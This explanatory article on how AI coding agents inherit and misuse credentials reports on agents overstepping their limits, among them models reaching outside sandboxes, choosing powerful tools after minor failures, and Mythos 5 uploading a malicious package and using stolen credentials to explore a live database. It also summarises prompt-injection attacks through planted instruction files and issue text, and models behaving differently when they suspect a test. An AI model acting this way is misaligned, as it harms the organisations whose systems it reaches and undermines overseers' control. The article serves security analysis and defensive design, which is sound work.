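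Asking people to decide in advance does not necessarily produce better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) reports results for 113 participants who supervised a simulated agent that started actions beyond its user's original request. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The group that wrote rules blocked less of the overreach than either of the others. Most of their rules told the agent to ask them later, and people then explicitly approved most of the excessive actions. The rules had mostly postponed the decision to the moment when people were least likely to think about it.

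### When a model reviews the request

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. At OpenAI, a similar reviewer approves about 99% of the Codex actions that go beyond the sandbox. In the sample of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720, rejected seven, and left only three to the user.

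Automated review is probably better than reflexive clicking, but it does not supply the missing authorisation. Anthropic's reviewer compares each action with what the user has asked for, and by default it exempts standard uses of credentials. It is meant to stop an agent that searches files for spare tokens, but it will normally let the agent push to the session's working branch with the developer's saved login, since that is ordinary work. The review rests on the assumption that the developer has decided to share that login.

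The reviewer also has to infer consent from casual instructions. In Anthropic's early tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's instruction as consent. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A person reading the transcript might make the same mistake, because the user never stated how far the agent could go.

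### Runs with nobody to ask

A build job may have no user to answer a prompt, so whoever sets up the job must choose in advance what happens. Codex has a "never" policy, under which it does not stop for approval. GitHub's agent has an option that approves all tools automatically. Claude Code can also skip its prompts, but Anthropic recommends this only inside an isolated container or virtual machine.

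Claude Code also has a stricter mode for scripts and build jobs, in which it runs only tools and commands from a list approved beforehand. The list for a testing job might contain one command, "npm test", and permission to read files. Approving such a list is closer to an explicit decision than most approvals given in a terminal, because a person writes the list before the job runs, a colleague can reject it, and the repository records who changed it.

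But the list of commands still doesn't cover credentials. If the job's environment contains a database password, "npm test" runs with access to it, even if the person who wrote the list never considered that.

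## What agents do with the credentials they inherit

An agent may never use a credential it inherits, or may use it just as its user would have wanted. When something goes wrong, it is usually because an outsider has written text that leads the agent to misuse the credential, or because the agent has gone beyond its task while trying to finish it. The first is a form of the confused deputy problem, which programmers named decades before AI agents existed.

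### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a fault on a commercial time-sharing service, a computer that many customers paid to share. The service offered a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics on how people used the programming language.

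The same directory contained the service's billing records. One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened it and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had its own permission to write statistics, and it was writing output at a customer's request, so nobody had broken in. But to open the output file, it gave the operating system only the file's name. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions because nothing in the request showed that the name came from someone with fewer permissions. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy.

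The problem arises only when a deputy has authority that the requester lacks, the requester can influence how the deputy uses it, and the system checks only the deputy's authority. Capabilities remove the third condition. The customer would open the output file and pass the open file to the compiler, much as the shell did for the word counter described earlier. A customer who could not open the billing file could not pass it to the compiler. The compiler could instead check the customer's rights before opening each file, but its programmers would have to remember to add that check everywhere the compiler opens a file.

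A coding assistant connected to GitHub can be a deputy of the same kind. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) consider a user who connects one through GitHub's MCP server with an older type of access token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, the agent needs just two read-only tools in that repository.

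In May 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs, an agent-security company, showed how an outsider could exploit an agent's GitHub token. An instruction they planted in a public repository led an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish what it found. The outsider had no access to the private repositories, but GitHub checked only the agent's token, which did have access.

A newer type of token, restricted to reading the one repository, would have prevented this. But people create the broad token because their next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository.

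### When the deputy reads instructions

In Hardy's account, the customer controlled only a file name. The compiler's code determined everything else, so no wording of the request would have made the compiler send the customer the billing records. A deployment script's code likewise determines how the script uses a key.

While an agent runs, its model chooses which operation to perform with a key, and on which resource, based on the text in its conversation. That text may include the user's request, the project's files and a stranger's comment. An outsider who can add to it may therefore influence both what the agent does and where it does it.

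Capabilities limit the damage a confused deputy can do, but they don't ensure that a deputy whose job is to interpret text will interpret it correctly. Suppose an agent can only read one proposed change and post a review of it. It cannot publish anyone's private repositories, but a stranger's text can still influence the review, and the agent needs the right to post reviews to do its job.

Ordinary software can misuse inherited keys too. The altered tj-actions/changed-files action took secrets from build machines without any AI, and a package's installation script can read the same environment variables that an agent can. Scripts can also treat text as instructions. In script injection, a workflow inserts an issue's title into a shell command, and any shell syntax in the title becomes part of the command.

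Inherited access was dangerous before agents existed, and a stolen publishing token does the same damage whichever program leaked it. But attacking through a dependency is harder than attacking through an agent, because the attacker has to get altered code into something the victim installs. The victim can defend against this by installing only a specific version that somebody has checked. Script injection is easier to fix than attacks on agents, because a workflow's author can pass untrusted text, such as a title, to the script as data that the shell doesn't interpret.

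Neither remedy works for an agent that sorts issues, because the model has to interpret an issue's title to sort it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes script injection, which requires control over a command's syntax, from attacks on agents, which work through the meaning of ordinary sentences. So the objection is a good reason to restrict scripts too, but agents add a risk that the usual fixes do not remove.

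### Attacks on live workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tests prompt injection by running real GitHub workflows, whereas researchers often use simulated environments in which stand-ins replace the agent's tools. The software creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow that contains an agent, submits an outsider's contribution and inspects what happened to the repository. The study covers only fully automated workflows, which run without a maintainer's prior approval.

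The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on workflows that used Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, and Cline, another coding agent. They ran each scenario five times, and on GitHub all five runs always had the same result. Every provider's agent was open to at least one attack that the researchers rated highly severe. Five of ten attempts to obtain credentials succeeded, counting each pairing of a scenario and a workflow as one attempt.

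The outcome depended heavily on where the outsider put the text. Some attacks put it in the description of a pull request or issue, and others in an instruction file added to the proposed change. Coding agents look for files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, in which a project's owners explain how to work on the code. When the workflow downloads a proposed change, it also downloads any instruction file the outsider has added, and the harness presents that file to the model as guidance from the owners.

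Six of the nine models resisted every description-based attack counted in this comparison. Only two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both instruction-file attacks, and the other seven followed both. Much of the fault therefore lies in the harness, which gives a stranger's file the owners' authority before the model responds to it. The two exceptions suggest that a better model can partly compensate. All nine models now have successors, which may do better.

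Removing a key from a command's environment is not enough to protect it, as one attack on the Gemini workflow shows. Gemini's harness does not pass its model key to the commands it starts, but the outsider's instruction file led the agent to run a command that read the key from the harness's own process. Linux allows this when the command and the harness run under the same account. The attack worked in all five runs, while the same instruction in a pull request description failed in all five runs with each of three Gemini models.

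However, the researchers had changed the event that starts the Gemini workflow from pull_request, which Google's version uses, to pull_request_target, so that the project's secrets would be available for changes from forks. The theft of the model key therefore works against projects that have made the same switch, not against the workflow as Google supplies it. The researchers consider the switch natural for a project that wants automatic reviews of outsiders' contributions. They are probably right, since the agent can't reach its model without the key.

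Other attacks don't depend on the switch. The researchers argue that an outsider can still obtain the job token or manipulate a review under pull_request. GitHub makes the token read-only in that case, so a thief would gain little from a public project. Manipulating the review may do more harm. In one scenario, a pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw and an instruction file saying that another team reviewed such code. Claude had found the flaw without the instruction file, but with it reported only unrelated problems. No credential leaked, but the agent used its right to review code in a way that served the outsider.

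Isbarov and colleagues also compared live results with the predictions of three simulators. Of 69 attack channels, or routes by which an attack might work, 14 succeeded on GitHub. The researchers deliberately included channels that they expected GitHub's infrastructure to block, so this proportion does not estimate how often attackers succeed. The best simulator missed ten of the 14 and the other two missed all of them. The simulated machines did not contain the token that checkout saves on a real one, so an agent that followed the outsider's instruction found nothing to leak, which shows how a test without the host's credentials can make an unsafe agent look safe.

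The researchers then tried several defences against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also ran five ordinary reviews to see what drawbacks each defence had.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary reviews that still worked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Stop checkout saving the job token | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Delete .md files, including instruction files, after download | 3 | 4 |
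| All three | 2 | 4 |
| All three, and run only for trusted authors | 0 | 3 |

Stopping checkout from saving the token offers the best trade-off, since it blocked three attacks with no downside. The defence in the last row gets its apparently perfect result by refusing to review strangers' contributions, but reviewing those is often the reason for having the agent. A manipulated review was among the attacks that still succeeded against the first three defences combined. It required no shell command or stolen key, so restricting either did little to stop it.

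Five runs are too few for firm conclusions. Based on the researchers' 95% interval, an attack that failed all five times could still succeed in up to 43% of attempts. The researchers also reported the vulnerabilities to the providers, some of whom may since have fixed them. Still, the workflows they tested are common. In September 2026, a GitHub search for Anthropic's action alone found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to it.

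### How many workflows let strangers in

GitInject shows what can happen in particular workflows. In their May 2026 study, Wang, Hou and colleagues estimated how many workflows outsiders could exploit. They built a program that marks text an outsider can write, such as an issue title, and traces where a workflow sends it. The program flagged 519 of 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. The researchers confirmed that 496 of the flagged workflows, nearly 4% of all those tested, were exploitable under their assumptions. Of these, 343 were previously unknown.

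In the repository for OpenAI's Codex, whenever anyone opened an issue, a workflow put its title and text into the agent's prompt and asked for suitable labels. A later job applied the labels the agent returned. An outsider could try to influence the agent directly, or could influence its output and, through that, the later job.

In this example, the later job would only apply the wrong labels. In other workflows, an agent influenced in the same way could run shell commands or change files. The 496 openings therefore differ in how much damage they allow, depending on the agent's tools and the job's credentials. Some workflows in the sample don't contain an agent in the full sense, because their AI component only sends text to a model and returns the answer.

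The method also seems likely to miss agents that start on a schedule and then fetch the latest issues with their own tools, because it follows text that the workflow itself passes along.

The packaged actions that workflow authors use are part of the cause. Of 1,033 actions listed or described as AI-assisted, only 21 had a setting to restrict who could trigger them. An author using any of the others would have to add that restriction separately. The researchers reported 187 of the new cases to maintainers. Of the 26 who replied, 24 accepted or fixed the problem. Most of those who didn't reply may not have read the message, but their workflows presumably remained vulnerable.

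### Too much authority without an attacker

An agent can also misuse its access when every instruction comes from its user. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, three with limited rights and three with broader ones. Any of the six can complete the task.

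In one scenario, a user asks the agent to record that an employee has a new manager, and the agent can choose from six tools. Three limited tools make the change through the normal personnel system, which checks it and keeps a log. The other three are more powerful. One of them writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to change every company directory at once. To imitate ordinary faults, each limited tool fails the first time with a temporary error and works if the agent tries again, while the powerful tools always work.

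The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool when it had a limited one it had not yet tried. Six of eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were all below 10%.

GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but it did so in 13 more after one limited tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed. A script that hits a temporary error usually stops or retries the operation, because its author wrote nothing else for it to do. An agent is useful partly because it looks for another way, and an inherited administrator login may provide one.

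The test is partly artificial, since few real systems offer six tools that do the same thing. It is also somewhat lenient. Once all three limited tools have failed, it no longer counts a switch to a powerful one, even though retrying any of the limited tools would have worked.

An agent might choose better if it could see how much authority each tool carries. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, rerunning all 544 scenarios on eight models in October. In one version, they labelled each tool with its type of access and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. These labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, halving the rate for the model that improved most. Labels giving each tool's typical response time did not have this effect, so the models were responding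 to the privilege information and not just to the extra text.

With most models, the labels mainly delayed the agent's use of powerful tools until it had tried the limited ones. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. Even in the best case, though, the agent completed only 51.1% of tasks without any powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

Inherited credentials are harder to label. The AWS command-line tool, for example, finds a login automatically, so the model doesn't choose between a weaker and a stronger credential. The model may also have no information about whether that login can read one bucket or delete the whole account.

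### Secrets in the environment

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested environment variables more directly, using an agent built on GPT-5.1 with tools for files, shell commands, web requests and build pipelines. In one scenario, secrets in the agent's environment appeared in its output, logs or network requests in 100% of runs. After Goel removed them from the environment, the figure was 0%.

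Each of these percentages comes from only ten runs, because the experiment's 80 runs covered four scenarios, each with and without a defence. By the kind of interval that GitInject uses, ten leaks in ten runs are consistent with a true rate as low as about 72%. Goel wrote all the scenarios, used one model and warns against applying the rates elsewhere. Goel also links the result to agents running untrusted commands or scripts, so it does not show how often an agent leaks secrets in ordinary work.

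The 0% result was also almost inevitable, since an agent can't leak a secret from its environment once the secret has been removed. The more useful finding is that the agent completed its task in all ten runs without the secrets, so the developer would have lost nothing by withholding them. That won't be true of every task.

In another of Goel's scenarios, the agent only needed to read and write files, but it used the shell or otherwise exceeded its task in four of ten runs. Removing the unnecessary tools stopped this, though the agent then completed six tasks instead of seven. With such small numbers, that difference could be due to chance.

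### Credentials beyond a boundary

Anthropic has a larger test of whether a model will use things it was not supposed to reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help to finish the work. A Chinese news summary, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), reports that the test has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that the bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The instructions may include pressure to hurry or to search, but never permission to leave the sandbox. The models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

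The rates vary widely depending on what is counted. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they used what they found much less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. For the narrowest measure, which counts only use without a reasonable basis for thinking it was allowed, 杨 gives 0.6% to 1.6% for the recent models and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

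This is a large improvement in a short time. Anthropic has not fully established the cause but thinks training models to respect boundaries may have contributed. It also warns that the rates are not probabilities of misuse in real work, because every scenario contains a temptation.

The models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a separate set of audits of Mythos 5.2 that examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested was linked to a choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The low rates are encouraging, but until Anthropic reports this, it is hard to tell whether they would hold on a developer's laptop.

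These test results are also hard to apply to inherited credentials. In Anthropic's test, the credential is outside the model's sandbox, which gives the model at least some sign that it should leave the credential alone. A key in the agent's own environment carries no such sign, so a model that respects every boundary it meets may still use an inherited administrator login.

When Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. Similarly, a developer could name the accounts an agent may use for a task. This would not block misuse, but it would give the agent information that the inherited credentials don't include.

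In actual use, Anthropic detected overreach in under 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), according to its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's safety. In these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task, not to pursue an aim of its own. The figure is not comparable with the much higher ones from the sandbox test, because one long session can include hundreds of completions, most of which offer no opportunity to overreach, and monitoring may not classify the use of an inherited login as overreach.

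### Three incidents

On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line agent on npm, the main public store for JavaScript packages. GitInject cites Cline's own account for the date. Wang, Hou and colleagues summarise an analysis of such an attack by Snyk, a security vendor. In that attack, text in an issue steered an agent in a GitHub workflow. The attack then planted files in the cache that workflows share, and a release workflow picked them up.

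The agent followed a stranger's text while handling an issue. It did not need a publishing credential, because its access to the cache was enough to influence the release workflow, which had one. The maintainers had given that workflow the right to publish and had separately let outsiders' issues reach an agent, and the shared cache connected the two decisions. Snyk sells tools for finding such weaknesses, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them, but Cline's account confirms the unauthorised publication.

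The second incident involved a stolen credential. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that 15 real systems ran the package in the roughly one hour it was available.

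One of them was a security company's scanner, which checks new packages for malware by installing them. The package sent the company's credentials back to Mythos 5. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, the model then used those credentials to explore the company's live database.

Nobody had granted Mythos 5 any access to that company. The test's misconfiguration gave it internet access, and it obtained the credentials through an attack. The credential inheritance happened in the company's scanner, where the malicious package could apparently reach the logins available to the scanner. That part of the incident supports the earlier objection that ordinary software can also misuse inherited keys. The scanner existed to run untrusted code, so it was a particularly bad place for a live database credential.

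Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but it first searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released versions.

The third case is the closest to everyday credential inheritance but has the weakest source. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant doing a routine code review read all the environment variables on the computer when it could not find its configuration file, and exposed working passwords. TechRadar published the article and tagged it with the names of NordLayer, a security company, and one of its products. The story therefore probably comes from a vendor with something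 to sell, and is better treated as an illustration than as an established event.

If the account is accurate, the assistant responded to a small failure by looking more widely than the task required, roughly as the tool experiments would predict. Because it ran on the same computer, it could read every variable that its host process could, including passwords presumably meant for other programs.

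## Acting as someone and acting for someone

An agent that uses a developer's saved login looks like the developer to every service it contacts. A company could instead give the agent its own account, or a token that names both the agent and the developer. The choice affects who gets the blame for an action, and often which actions the agent can take.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, January 2020), an extension to OAuth published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, distinguishes two ways for one principal to use another's rights. When A impersonates B, A has B's rights within some context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". Under delegation, B passes some of its rights to A, which keeps a separate identity and acts explicitly on B's behalf.

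An employee who logs in with a manager's password is impersonating the manager, while one who signs a letter in their own name on the manager's behalf is using delegated authority.

Impersonation can be legitimate and limited. The standard allows an impersonation token that works only for certain operations, for a short time, or only once. An inherited login usually has no such limits, because it was issued for all of the developer's work.

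*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an agent running under a local user account both impersonates the user and has broad access. According to NIST, this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show who did something so that they cannot credibly deny it. A developer may be blamed for an agent's mistake, or may blame the agent for something they did themselves.

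### One deletion in three logs

Suppose a developer called Ines asks an agent to clear out old test data, and the agent deletes a file from the company's storage service. The service's log could record the deletion in three ways.

```
14:02  delete  tests/march.db  user=ines
14:02  delete  tests/march.db  user=cleanup-agent
14:02  delete  tests/march.db  user=ines  actor=cleanup-agent
```

In the first entry, the agent used Ines's key. In the second, it used its own service account, so the log identifies the agent but not the person who gave it the task. If forty people use the same agent, an investigator has to match the time of the deletion against the harness's records, if it kept any. In the third, the agent presented a token that named both the agent and the person it was acting for.

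| | Ines's key | Agent's own account | Token naming both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the service distinguish Ines from the agent? | No | Yes, but it doesn't know who gave the task | Yes |
| Can the company withdraw only the agent's access? | Not without cutting off whatever else uses the key | Yes | Yes, though a token already issued may work until it expires |
| Can the agent have fewer rights than Ines? | Only if the key itself has fewer | Yes, but it can also have more | Yes |

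Ines can easily improve on the first arrangement if the service lets her create several keys. She can make one for the agent alone, restrict it, and later revoke it without disturbing her other programs. Some services also log which key a request used. The agent is still impersonating Ines, but the company gets some of the benefits of a separate account, provided the agent cannot reach her other keys.

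### A token with a subject and an actor

The token behind the third log entry could contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://storage.example.com",
  "exp": 1796479500,
  "sub": "ines@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent" },
  "scope": "tests.read tests.delete"
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss | The issuer, here the company's login server |
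| aud | The audience, meaning the service that should accept the token |
| exp | The expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 14:05 UTC on 5 December 2026 |
| sub | The subject, the person whose rights the agent is using |
| act | The actor, the party using those rights |
| scope | The operations that the token covers |

The login server signs the token, so the agent cannot remove its own name or add an operation without invalidating the signature. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the server can issue a token whose actor field names the second agent and contains another actor field naming the first. The standard requires services to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main fields, and to treat earlier actors as information only.

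To get such a token, the harness sends the login server a subject token, which represents Ines, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It can also specify the service and scope it wants. The server checks both tokens, decides whether this agent may act for Ines, and either issues the new token or refuses. To help the server decide, Ines's token can include a field called may_act, which names a party that may act for her. If the harness sends only Ines's token, the result can only be impersonation.

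The may_act field comes close to an explicit authorisation decision, because it names the agent before the agent has any access. But it does not state a purpose, and the company may have configured the server to add the same field to everyone's token.

The exchange does not normally cancel the tokens used in it. Ines's original token stays valid, and if the harness leaves it in a file that the agent's commands can read, the agent can skip the exchange and act as Ines. Revoking the original does not necessarily cancel the new token either, since the standard leaves that to each implementation. A short expiry limits the damage. Jones and colleagues also warn that a server should check who is asking for an exchange, because otherwise anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

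An ordinary OAuth token may include a client_id field, which identifies the application that requested the token. Remote MCP servers that use OAuth may therefore receive a token that identifies the harness as well as representing the user's approval. But an application's name is weaker evidence than an actor field. If Ines can delete a file by clicking a button in the same application, her deletion and the agent's may carry the same client_id.

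The pattern of one subject and one actor also does not fit every task. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several principals in one task. For example, an agent that finds a meeting time for two people has to read both calendars, so it would need a token for each person and have to use the right one for each request.

Delegation can also turn back into impersonation during a task. MCP's elicitation feature lets a connector ask the user for more information through the harness. NIST warns that the connector could ask for a password, which would allow the agent to log in as the user. MCP's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

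### When the agent can do more than its user

Giving an agent its own service account clearly separates it from its users, but can create a new confused deputy. Suppose a company adds an agent to its staff chat and gives it an account with enough access to answer questions from every department. Bruno, who works in sales, can read and edit sales records and read the shared calendar. Call his rights U and the agent's rights A.

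```
U = { read sales, edit sales, read calendar }
A = { read sales, read calendar, read payroll }
```

If the payroll system checks only the agent's account, Bruno can ask the agent what his colleagues earn, and the system will release the figures. He gains a right that is in A but not in U. If the agent impersonates Bruno instead, it cannot read the payroll, but it can edit sales records, which the company never intended it to do.

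Requiring both principals to have the right solves both problems. The agent then has only the intersection of the two sets:

```
U ∩ A = { read sales, read calendar }
```

For a payroll colleague who can read the calendar and the payroll but not the sales records, the same calculation gives "read calendar" and "read payroll". The company can therefore give one agent fairly broad rights, and each user gets only those they already had. A third set, the rights the task needs, can narrow this further. If Bruno's task is to summarise last month's sales, the token's scope can be "read sales" alone.

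Surapani and colleagues call the general principle attenuation, meaning that authority can shrink but never grow as it passes from one party to the next. The token exchange standard allows attenuation but does not require it. A service that reads the subject field and ignores the actor would give the agent all of Bruno's rights within the token's scope. It may be safer for the login server to calculate the intersection and put only those rights in the scope. Even a service that doesn't recognise actor fields can then enforce the limit, as long as it checks scopes.

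Intersection is sometimes too strict. An employee may be entitled to know how many days of leave they have left without being allowed to open the personnel database, and intersection would then prevent the agent from answering. The company could give the agent a narrow tool that returns only the balance of the person asking, and grant every employee the right to use it. People presumably give the agent the whole database instead because it takes less work.

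Intersection also doesn't control where information goes after the agent has read it. If the agent reads the payroll for someone entitled to see it and saves notes in a memory that all its users share, Bruno may later receive the figures without any request to the payroll system. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from and where it can go. A token with an actor field belongs to the first record. Such a token would also not stop a prompt injection that leads the agent to misuse rights that both the agent and its user have.

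### How a program proves which program it is

The actor token has to come from somewhere. If the agent proves its identity with a permanent key in a file, any program that copies the key can claim to be the agent. Workload identity avoids this by having the platform that runs a program vouch for it. (A workload is a program, or a group of them, running on such a platform.)

When a program requests an identity, the platform's identity service checks facts that the program does not have to prove with a secret, such as which machine it is on, which container image it came from and which account it runs under. This check is called attestation. If the facts match an entry that an administrator has registered, the service issues a short-lived certificate or token with the program's name. The program uses it to log in to other services and gets a new one before it expires. Kubernetes' pod tokens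 and GitHub's identity tokens, described earlier, work in broadly this way. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a common format for such identities across platforms.

A certificate is harder to misuse than a plain token because the program must prove that it has the matching private key. It does this without sending the key, so somebody who copies only the certificate cannot use it. Anyone who obtains an ordinary OAuth token can present it, so NIST recommends a similar protection for these tokens, called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession.

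Agyn, an open-source agent platform that Benkovich and Valkov (2026) described in May, does this at start-up. When a user messages an agent and no instance of it is running for that conversation, a program called the orchestrator collects the secrets the agent's tools will need, requests a network identity for the new instance and has Kubernetes start it in its own pod. The instance receives an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use to identify themselves.

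When the agent contacts one of the platform's services, both sides present certificates before any application code runs. Agyn's gateway takes the agent's identity from the connection and passes it on with the request, so each later service can identify the calling agent. Policies allow each agent to reach only the services somebody has listed for it. By default, the orchestrator stops an agent after five idle minutes and deletes its identity. The agent's files and conversation remain, and the next message starts a new instance with a new identity.

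This arrangement removes two causes of inherited access seen in the earlier examples. The agent does not start in a shell where a developer has already logged in, and its identity lasts no longer than the running program. The arrangement also works with existing products, since Agyn supplies ready-made versions of Claude Code and Codex. Each instance serves one user and one task, so the platform should be able to connect an agent's certificate to the person who requested the task, even though the certificate identifies the agent.

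Benkovich and Valkov work for the company that makes Agyn, and their evaluation is a table comparing its features with those of four other platforms. They report no attacks on the system and no measurements of it in use. Their conclusion that even a compromised model "cannot leak credentials or access unauthorised services" is therefore a design goal. A compromised model could still misuse the services its agent is allowed to reach, and they list finer limits on network connections as future work. The agent's tools also still need ordinary keys for services outside the platform, such as a public code host, because these services will not usually accept Agyn's certificates.

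Workload identity is harder to establish on a laptop. A platform can verify only a unit it can tell apart from others, such as a pod or a user account. If the agent and the developer's other programs run under one account, an identity service that checks only the account would give them all the same identity. NIST says the infrastructure an agent runs on greatly affects how it can be identified. For agents that stay on local machines, it recommends a hardened harness and suggests a sandbox such as a tightly controlled container. A container would also let the identity service tell the agent apart from the other programs.

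### Published standards and drafts

A company can give its agents separate identities without waiting for new standards. The table shows the status of the main specifications.

| Specification | Status | Use for agents |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Published, 2020 | Tokens that name a subject and an actor |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Published | Makes a stolen token harder to use |
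| Rich Authorization Requests | Published | Requests for narrower permissions than an ordinary scope can express |
| SPIFFE | Published | Identities for running programs |
| MCP authorisation for remote servers | Published, revised July 2026, optional | User approval through OAuth |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments | In development | Program identities that work across systems |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | In development | Access to another application through the company's login service |
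| Transaction Tokens | In development | Carrying the limits of a request along a chain of services |

The published standards leave gaps where companies have to connect systems. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications provide the actor field but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token, to state what type of entity the actor is, or to indicate that a server supports it. One company's login server might therefore write an actor in a form that another company's service can't process. McGuinness proposed a remedy in April in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF and that does not imply IETF approval. That version expired on 1 November.

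NIST is working on guidance rather than a new protocol. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples with commercial products. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project would produce a practical guide for organisations and consider standards including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE. It would not cover untrusted agents from outside the organisation.

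That exclusion keeps the project manageable, but it omits a hard case. An online shop doesn't control the agent a customer uses, and if the customer has given the agent their password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST's August article acknowledges this and says that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials for agents tied to a user's identity, but that this work is at an early stage.

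The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference session description, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments" (the page now uses "SI", for superintelligence, instead of "AI"). By then, the centre had released a summary of the responses, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) had appeared in October as the second article in NIST's series, but the demonstration was still only planned. NIST (2026) also published final guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

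Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a NIST request for information about agent security. The companies that responded mostly agreed on the direction, and Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation all favoured distinct identities for agents, with their own credentials, limited permissions and fast revocation. The respondents saw NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as an incomplete foundation for agents. Several of these companies sell identity or network security products and would benefit if every agent needed an identity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published version 1.0 of its own guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March without waiting for NIST.

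### What organisations report

Surveys from the autumn of 2026 suggest that practice lags behind these recommendations. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports that a quarter of companies run agents on APIs, the interfaces through which programs use online services, but that four in ten have not worked out how those agents log in. Agents in such companies probably inherit their host process's credentials, because inheritance requires no planning.

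*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without a person's approval, while 49% can audit every action an agent takes. Even the 49% may be too high, because an organisation with a complete log may say it can audit everything even if half the entries under an employee's name are an agent's.

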